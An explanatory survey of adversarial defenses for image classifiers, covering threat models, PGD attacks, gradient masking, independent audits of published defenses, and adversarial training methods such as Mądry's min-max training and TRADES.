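# Adversarial defenses that survived adaptive evaluation, and what distinguished them

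## How defenses are claimed, attacked and retested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph, such as a picture of a cat. People still see a cat, but an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, may label it a truck. Ordinary training gives no protection against this. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but 0.0% once an attacker can change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

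An adversarial defense is any method for raising that second number. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, puts the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defenses into three approaches: training the model to classify adversarial examples correctly, adding a second classifier that detects and rejects manipulated images, and filtering out the manipulation before the image reaches the model. It also counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A minority of defenses have kept most of the protection their authors claimed, in one case since 2017. Defenses are now claimed and retested in the same way for language models whose weights anyone can download, where the attacker retrains the model instead of altering an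 image.

### What a defense promises

No defense protects against every attacker, so a threat model defines which attacker a defense covers by specifying the attacker's goal, their knowledge, and what they may change and by how much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For images, the attacker usually wants any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), but sometimes wants a particular one (a targeted attack), which is harder to get.

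A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker may change these numbers only within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest distance allowed between the original list and the altered one. Researchers mostly measure that distance in two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

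Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The leaderboard sets the CIFAR-10 budget at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The l-infinity budget lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The two budgets allow quite different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An attacker with the l2 budget could instead change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone.

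The standard complaint about the norm-bounded threat model is that real attackers do not restrict themselves to norm-bounded changes. Carlini and colleagues concede this and call the threat model "highly limited". They defend it on the grounds that, although resisting small norm-bounded changes does not make a model safe in the world, a model that cannot resist them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The definition is also exact enough for different groups to test the same claim.

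Evaluations usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defense. This assumption comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, stated in 1883 for cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

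Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, offer a template for a complete claim: 90% accuracy within an l-infinity distance of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. If defenders claim security up to an l2 distance of 1.5, an attacker who fools the defense with a change measured in the l-infinity norm has learned something useful about it but has not broken it. Athalye et al. also rule out claims that rely on limiting the attacker's computing time, since in their view making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

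### The attack everyone starts from

A classifier gives each class a score, and a loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the scores for an input x fit the correct class y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker with white-box access can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. The attacker finds which way to change each pixel value from the gradient, ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss would grow if that value increased slightly.

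Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. (Despite the name, the attack climbs.) For an l-infinity budget it begins at a random point within the budget and repeats one update, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write in essentially this form:

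xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Proj then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. For example, if the attack starts from the original image with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upward, a pixel value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would make it 130, and Proj puts it back to 128. With an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and Proj shrinks the whole change to the image until its length is within the budget.

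The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. To check whether an attack has run for enough steps, they suggest doubling the number and seeing whether the attack succeeds on more images.

### Why a failed attack proves little

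A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report robust accuracy under a given attack, which is the share of images still classified correctly after that attack has run.

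Accuracy measured under PGD is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. If PGD finds an adversarial example for an image, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on the altered image, but if PGD finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist that the search missed. A better attack can therefore only lower the measured accuracy. Combining attacks can lower it further, since an image then counts as safe only if every attack fails on it.

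Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which someone has proved that no change within the budget alters the correct answer, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Where a defense has both a certified accuracy and an accuracy under attack, the two can be close. RobustBench lists one certified network with 32.24% proved and 32.64% under attack. Usually the gap is much wider, and most defenses have no proof at all. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method can.

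### Masked gradients

PGD needs a useful gradient to find adversarial examples. A defense can remove that gradient without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to a coarse grid before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD's failure makes the defense look robust, even though a larger change, still within the budget, may push many values over a rounding boundary at once and change the classification.

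Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defenses cause this by design, and a way around each. Some defenses contain a step with no usable derivative, like the rounding above. The attacker computes the model's answer with the step in place, but computes the gradient as though the step were a similar smooth function. If the step is a filter whose output looks much like its input, the attacker computes the gradient as though the filter changed nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many iterations. Other defenses add randomness, which makes a gradient from a single random draw misleading. Averaging over several draws fixes this, and ten draws per iteration were enough against one such defense. A few defenses first run a long optimization on the image, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the stages. The attacker then expresses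 the image in terms of other variables, chosen so that the optimization leaves the image unchanged.

Masking can also happen by accident. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient almost vanishes once a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds what remains to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though it doesn't change the network's decisions. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and the attack failed. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to measure the model's robustness far more accurately. In their main evaluation, the same model kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack using cross-entropy and 41.16%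 under one whose loss ignores scale.

The warning signs of gradient masking are results that should be impossible. A multi-step attack can do anything a one-step attack can, so if the one-step attack fools the model more often, the multi-step attack has got stuck. Black-box attacks, which only query the model, should never outperform white-box attacks, because an attacker with white-box access can use them too. An attack with no limit on the perturbation can replace a picture of a cat with a real picture of a truck, so it is faulty if it succeeds less than 100% of the time. An l-infinity budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing at that budget. It is also suspicious when random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed, or when a larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

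Passing these tests does not prove that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues, whose checklist includes most of them, warn that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item. They add that some of the strongest defenses known at the time, including the one by Mądry's group, do not meet every item.

### Three audits

The remedy for masking is an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. Researchers who propose a defense now usually include their own adaptive attack in the paper. Three independent audits have measured how far these self-tests can be trusted, each in a different way.

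Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partly, always within the threat model set in the defense's paper. The other two used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training or beforehand, and the attacks could not reduce the robustness that either claimed. The researchers left out two defenses with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security, so the audit provides no evidence about such guarantees.

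Defenses kept failing even as testing habits improved. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defenses whose authors had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, almost all with adaptive attacks in the original paper, and circumvented every one. Most added no robustness, because accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model without the defense. The attacks needed no new techniques. Typically, authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without thinking about how to change it for theirs. Tramèr and colleagues offered code or adversarial examples to all thirteen teams. Twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

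The auditors chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, and when two rested on the same idea they took only one. A sample chosen this way can include few of the many variants of adversarial training, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the field.

Croce and Hein tested a broader sample of defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps, halve the step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, and resume from the best point found so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the lead of the correct class by the spread among the top scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The third attack looks for the smallest change that changes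 the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. The variety matters because a single attack can overstate robustness. One model in the sample showed 89.48% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the other version of PGD.

They ran the set of attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 of a percentage point. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. It was also more than 10 points lower in seven of nine further tests of randomized defenses.

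AutoAttack is not adapted to each defense, so these losses are minimum estimates, and its developers recommend it only as a minimum test for new defenses. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and colleagues compromised when they built the RobustBench leaderboard. It uses AutoAttack as its standard retest but admits only models on which a standard test has a fair chance of working: the gradient must not be zero in general, the model must give the same output each time for the same input, and it may not run an optimization loop on the input. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, because this is the second warning sign above. This rule was prompted by a model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% after only extra restarts of Square Attack.

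The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, where results from stronger attacks replace AutoAttack's figure. In April 2026, a CIFAR-10 entry with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranked second instead of first because an attack suited to it lowered that figure to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind.

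This work now seems at least partly automatable. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the papers and code of published defenses and asked for working attacks. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defenses and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. These results are from mid-2025 models, and later models are much stronger.

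### What counts as survival

The totals from the AutoAttack audit hide a pattern that matters more than they do. The largest comparable group in Croce and Hein's results is 25 CIFAR-10 models, all tested at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Sorting the 49 models by how far each fell below its published robust accuracy gives this:

| Loss against the published claim | CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 | All other models |
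|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | 15 | 13 |
| Between 5 and 10 points | 1 | 7 |
| More than 10 points | 9 | 4 |

In the first column, which covers the setting researchers have studied most, claims either roughly held or were badly wrong. Fifteen models came within 4.72 points of their claim, one fell short by 5.74, and the rest fell short by 11.52 to 39.97. Losses are more spread out among the other models, which mix four datasets and several budgets, and seven of those models fall between the two groups.

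As a working definition, a defense has survived if later attacks within its own threat model have lowered its claimed robust accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Small losses are weak evidence against a defense because nearly every model has some, and part of the difference may be chance when the original evaluation used only a sample of the images.

Survival in this sense means that a defense's claimed accuracy held up, which is easier when the claim is modest. One of the two defenses that survived the 2018 audit had a claimed accuracy of only 16%. Among the 25 models, one that lost 11.52 points still classified 43.48% of attacked images correctly, while another that lost only 2.45 points ended at 34.95%. By this definition the first model broke and the second survived, even though the first is more robust.

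An empirical defense rests on attacks having failed, so "survived" can only mean that no attack has yet reduced its robust accuracy. The evidence gets better with time. Of the 15 models that held in 2020, RobustBench still listed 14 in April 2026, and the best known robust accuracy of each was unchanged to the second decimal. That is encouraging only if people have tried to break them since. RobustBench runs AutoAttack itself but relies largely on outsiders for stronger attacks, and they may not put much effort into attacking old models with middling scores.

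If a certified defense's proof is correct and its code does what the proof assumes, no attack within the budget can push accuracy on the certified test images below the certified figure, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues note that this guarantee applies only to the images for which someone ran the proof. It also doesn't cover attacks outside the stated norm.

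## PGD adversarial training as first published

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper made PGD the standard attack, and its claim of robustness has held up since. They used PGD both to attack networks and to generate the images for training them. Earlier versions of adversarial training usually generated examples with a single gradient step. Mądry's group first defined what a robust network would have to achieve, then looked for a training method that aimed at that goal.

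### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The 2017 paper adds an attacker to this average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x with correct classes y, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes the budget allows. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most with the weights fixed. The outer minimum is the defender's search for weights that keep even this worst loss small on average. If the whole expression gets close to zero, hardly any image has an allowed change that fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses to search.

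For a linear classifier, the inner maximum takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has two input features, weights (3, −1) and bias −1, and chooses class A when its score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.2) scores 3 × 0.5 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.3. If A is the correct class, the classifier is right by a margin of 0.3. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.1 will lower the first feature, because its weight is positive, and raise the second, because its weight is negative. The margin falls by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4, to −0.1, and the predicted label flips. No allowed change lowers the margin further, so the worst input is (0.4, 0.3).

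In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so a single step of this kind may miss the worst point, which is why Mądry's group used PGD.

### The training loop

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct classes.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Run PGD from there against the network's current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images only, and adjust the weights to lower it, as in ordinary training.

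The loop then repeats with the next batch and the new weights. On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. On the other dataset, MNIST, which contains small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, it took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry's group did not restart the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start in the next pass through the data. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so each CIFAR-10 batch needs eight such pairs of passes, seven for the attack and one for the weight update, compared with one in ordinary training.

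Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, which looks like a mistake, because the worst change to an image depends on the weights and moves when they do. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

with both gradients taken with respect to θ. The movement of δ* drops out because, at a maximum, a small allowed shift has nothing to gain.

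For the linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the worst-case margin is 0.5w₁ + 0.2w₂ + b − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|). Near the weights (3, −1), its slope is 0.4 in w₁ and 0.3 in w₂. These slopes equal the two features of the worst input, (0.4, 0.3), so holding that input fixed and differentiating the margin gives the same result. Adding (0.4, 0.3) to the weights gives (3.4, −0.7) and raises the worst-case margin from −0.1 to 0.15.

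Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Mądry and colleagues note that common network components put kinks in the loss, though training will practically never land exactly on one. They also note that PGD finds only local maxima, but argue that the theorem still holds for a smaller set of changes within which the local maximum is the highest point. The paper's corollary, that the gradient at any maximizer gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, can also fail when two attacks tie. If the loss is θ under one attack and −θ under another, then at θ = 0 any step that helps against one hurts against the other, so the worst-case loss rises whichever way the weights move. The theorem is therefore a good reason to try the loop, but it doesn't prove that the loop works. The better evidence is that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training on both datasets.

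### How close PGD gets to the maximum

All this depends on PGD finding something near the true inner maximum. To check, Mądry's group started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images from each dataset, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers, and much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. The end points, however, lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, in nearly perpendicular directions, so the loss seems to have many separate peaks of almost equal height.

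Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients will do significantly better than PGD, so a network trained against PGD will resist all such attacks. They compared this restriction on the attacker to the one in cryptography, where proofs usually assume limited computing time.

The experiment only partly supports the conjecture. Agreement among PGD runs can't rule out a higher loss maximum that PGD never reaches, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Small differences in loss also matter when an image is close to being misclassified. On MNIST, a single 100-step run left accuracy at 91.8%, and 20 restarts lowered it to 89.3%. So for about one image in forty, the first random start missed an adversarial example that a later one found.

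Network size also affected the results. The smallest MNIST networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 43.7% to 45.8%. Adversarial training still lowered the wide network's clean accuracy, which was 95.2% with ordinary training. Mądry's group called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it. Models around tenth place on RobustBench, which are larger and also use extra training data, now keep about 67% accuracy under attack.

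### Nine years of retests

Mądry's group invited attacks on its own networks. It first published the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret, so attackers had to build adversarial examples on other networks and hope they would transfer. In this round of the *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the best outside attack reduced accuracy to 92.76%. In the parallel *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), nobody beat the organizers' own transfer attack, which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. The group then released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks, starting with its own PGD results.

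| White-box test | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | MNIST at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' PGD, late 2017 | 47.04% | 89.62% |
| Audit of 2018 | 47% | not tested |
| Best outside entry in the challenge | 44.71% (by August 2018) | 88.00% (August 2021) |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On MNIST, twelve outside entries over nearly four years together lowered robust accuracy by 1.62 percentage points, and the organizers closed the challenge in May 2022. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to lower the claimed robust accuracy by three points. Most of that drop came from an improved version of PGD, which alone lowered accuracy to 44.28%, so a better gradient-based attack existed, though not a much better one.

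On MNIST, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both improved versions of PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. Square Attack's better result is a warning sign of masked gradients. Mądry's group had already found a likely cause in the network's first layer, which used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three compared pixels with a threshold and output zero below it. Small changes to a dark pixel therefore have no effect, which protects the network, but the gradient there is also zero, which hinders PGD. The masking raised the accuracy measured with PGD by only about two percentage points.

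### Why the claim held

Adversarial training minimizes the same loss that the attacker tries to maximize. Throughout training, it searches for high-loss points within the perturbation budget and updates the model to lower the loss there. An attacker who searches within that budget is looking for the same points, and the defense has no filter or random component to bypass.

Adversarial training works only as well as the attack used in training. One defense in the 2018 audit encoded each pixel value as a string of zeros and ones, which removes the usable gradient, and then ran the same training loop with a substitute attack designed for such inputs. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what plain PGD training achieves, and attributed the failure to the weakness of the attack used in training.

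The gradients of Mądry's network also stayed usable on CIFAR-10, so the first evaluation was already close to the network's true robustness. The paper's figures follow the expected order, with stronger attacks leaving lower accuracy. Accuracy was 64.2% on examples transferred from an independently trained copy, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. The network misclassified more than half the images under an ordinary attack, which makes the claim unimpressive but also means that the attack was working and that there was less hidden weakness for later attackers to find.

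The guarantee in the min-max objective, though, depends on the true inner maximum. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a small training loss does not prove that the model is robust.

### Changes measured in another norm

Both claims are about the l-infinity norm, and the protection does not carry over well to other norms. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the 0.3 limit on the change to each pixel and used an attack that keeps the sum of all changes (the l1 norm) small, so it alters fewer pixels by larger amounts. They made the examples on three undefended networks and tested them on the defended MNIST network. At one setting, 99.6% of the attacks succeeded. PGD examples could match this rate only with a total change nearly five times as large.

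This evidence is weaker than it looks because the successful examples had an average l2 size of 5.8, and Mądry's group had already remarked that changes of size 4 on MNIST can mislead people too. At an l2 size of 2.6, the success rate was 39.9%. However, these were transferred examples, and an attacker using the defended network's own weights should need smaller changes.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran such an evaluation in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, using many attacks per image, including several that need no gradients. They found that the defended network's adversarial examples were as small as those of undefended networks, both under the l2 norm and when counting only how many pixels change. Mądry and colleagues had reported the opposite for the l2 norm, with quite good accuracy up to a size of 4.5. But they had measured this with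 PGD, and the network's threshold filters probably kept PGD from finding smaller adversarial examples. If so, the network had a badly masked gradient under the l2 norm, even though it passed its l-infinity retests. Mądry and colleagues had mentioned l2 robustness only in a side remark and made no formal claim about it.

Schott and colleagues also question the MNIST result within the norm used for training. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 almost never has any effect if the classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearer value. They found that this rounding alone is nearly as robust as adversarial training. The network seems to have learned something similar with its threshold filters, although when Mądry's group hand-built a network with the features they had seen, PGD fooled it on every test image. The result also depends on the perturbation limit. According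 to Schott and colleagues, their own rounding-based model would have come out ahead at a limit of 0.35 instead of 0.3. Sharma and Chen retrained Mądry's network at 0.4 and got 11.35% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, the same as a network that labels every digit a one.

Pixels in photographs take many intermediate values, so rounding offers no such shortcut on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy claimed on CIFAR-10 is much lower than on MNIST, but its survival under later attacks is better evidence for the method.

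### Cascade adversarial training

The other defense that survived the 2018 audit was a related method from *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017). Na and colleagues had noticed that multi-step adversarial examples transfer well between networks trained by the same method. They therefore trained one network with one-step adversarial examples, attacked the finished network with a multi-step attack, and stored the resulting images. They then trained a second network on the stored images, clean images, and one-step examples made against that network as it trained. The loss also penalized any difference between the network's internal representations of a clean image and its attacked version. The method takes less computation than PGD adversarial training because training the second network never requires a multi-step attack on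 it.

On CIFAR-10, the second network correctly classified 91.5% of clean images and 42.5% of images under a five-step attack with a budget of 4/255. Na and colleagues also ran a much stronger optimization-based attack on 100 images. The network classified only 15 of them correctly, compared with 4 for a network given plain one-step training.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower this claimed accuracy either, which they put at 15 or 16% for a budget of 0.015. They noted that PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same budget. If Na and colleagues had stopped at the five-step attack and claimed 42.5%, the audit would presumably have counted their defense as broken. It survived because they had already run the attack that would have broken the larger claim. However, the 15% comes from a sample of only 100 images, so chance could move it by several points.

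### When one step is not enough

Na and colleagues used one-step examples to save time, and many others have tried to replace PGD with a single step altogether. The usual choice is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full budget at once: x + ε · sign(∇L). This is the attack from the linear example, and if the loss were linear within the budget it would find the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues compared the outcome for their wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255:

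| Images used in training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on attacked images than on clean ones and had no resistance at all to PGD.

Training can lower the loss on one-step examples by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image points toward a harmless perturbation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), summarizing earlier work by Tramèr's group, describes the second outcome as a degenerate solution in which the network's gradients produce "easy" adversarial examples. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such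 networks. The loss rises sharply very close to the image and then drops, so a full-sized step lands beyond the peak. Na and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem in their one-step-trained networks. The gradient at a slightly attacked image could point weakly against the gradient at the clean image, so that moving further in the original direction reduced the loss.

The change, called catastrophic overfitting, can happen suddenly in the middle of training. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD falling to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM shoots up. Clean accuracy stays high, so someone who monitors only clean accuracy and the training loss won't notice. It doesn't happen in every run. Gomes trained a smaller network with FGSM at 8/255, and one run reached 26.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 27.5% from PGD training. Another run collapsed, with 73.0%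 under FGSM and 0.0% under both PGD and AutoAttack.

Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting the single step from a random point within the budget, instead of from the clean image, usually prevents the collapse. A likely reason is that the network then trains on a different attacked version of each image every time, and it is harder to bend the loss surface around all of them than around one. The method takes little compute and also did fairly well on retest. Croce and Hein lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 46.06% to 43.21%, within a point of Mądry's network, though its clean accuracy was almost four points lower than that network's. On MNIST, its accuracy fell more, from 88.77% to 82.93%.

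Random starts don't always prevent collapse, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that many fast methods can still collapse. A 2022 variant draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the result back to it. Other variants adapt the step size to each image or add a penalty to the loss. The cause of the collapse is still disputed. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the network comes to treat the one-step change as a trigger, like a pattern planted in its training data. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to gradual drift in the weights. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares these fast methods, still describes multi-step PGD training as the de facto standard.

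## Adversarial training since 2018 and what it costs

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Mądry's network classifies 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its best successors classify about 74% correctly. The successors also train on images attacked with PGD, and differ from Mądry's network mainly in their loss, their size and the number of images they train on.

### The TRADES loss

Mądry's loop trains only on attacked images, so it has no setting for trading a little robustness for a little more clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) added one in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs it misclassifies under some allowed change, into two parts. Natural error covers the inputs it misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error covers inputs it classifies correctly but that are so close to the decision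 boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, that an allowed change can move them across it.

Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

min over θ of E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes. CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities move when the attacker changes the image, and PGD searches for the change that moves them most. The parameter β, which Zhang's group writes as 1/λ, sets how heavily the loss penalizes this movement.

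Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the attacked version, while network B gives it 0.7 and 0.65. A has a cross-entropy of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23, and B has 0.36 and 0.006. With β = 1, A has the lower total loss (0.33 against 0.36). With β = 6, B has a much lower loss (0.39 against 1.46). At β = 0 the method is ordinary training. As β grows without limit, the best network is one that gives the same output for every image, because no attack can change that output.

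Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form is an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution. The proof assumes two classes and an exact inner maximum. A ten-class network trained with PGD doesn't meet either assumption, because PGD only approximates the maximum, so the evidence for TRADES, as for Mądry's loop, is how well its networks withstand attack. The group reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in a setting where the 2018 audit had found no defense above 47%. TRADES survived later testing with AutoAttack, which lowered the network's robust accuracy by a few points to about 53%.

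### Settings that mask gradients

The result does not hold for every setting of β. In TRADES, both the attack and the defense work on the distance between two of the network's own outputs, so training can make that distance hard for PGD to increase even when the network is not robust. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this happens often. They mostly used CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and trained ten networks at each setting with different random seeds. They called a network unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under the black-box Square Attack.

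| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 unstable | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With β = 3 and batches of 128, cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 removed the problem in all ten runs.

Accuracy under PGD can be misleading. Of two networks trained with identical settings, the unstable one had 28.7% accuracy under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack, while the stable one had 24.4% and 20.3%. The network with the higher PGD accuracy was therefore about half as robust as the other. During training, the unstable network sometimes classified attacked images better than clean ones, as networks do after catastrophic overfitting. Some unstable networks recovered without intervention. For the others, Li and colleagues propose monitoring how well the attack converges and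 adding random noise to the images when it stops converging.

The later CIFAR-10 records probably don't have this problem. The strongest uses β = 5 and batches of 2,048, well on the stable side of the table, and its published figure was measured with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack.

### From 44% to 74%

The second term of TRADES never uses the correct label, so training can also use unlabelled images. This helps because learning to resist attacks seems to take far more examples than learning to classify, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with unlabelled images in a method called robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels the extra images and the robust network then trains on both sets. Image generators later provided an almost unlimited supply of extra images.

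| Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87% | 44.04% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.6% | 75.28% |

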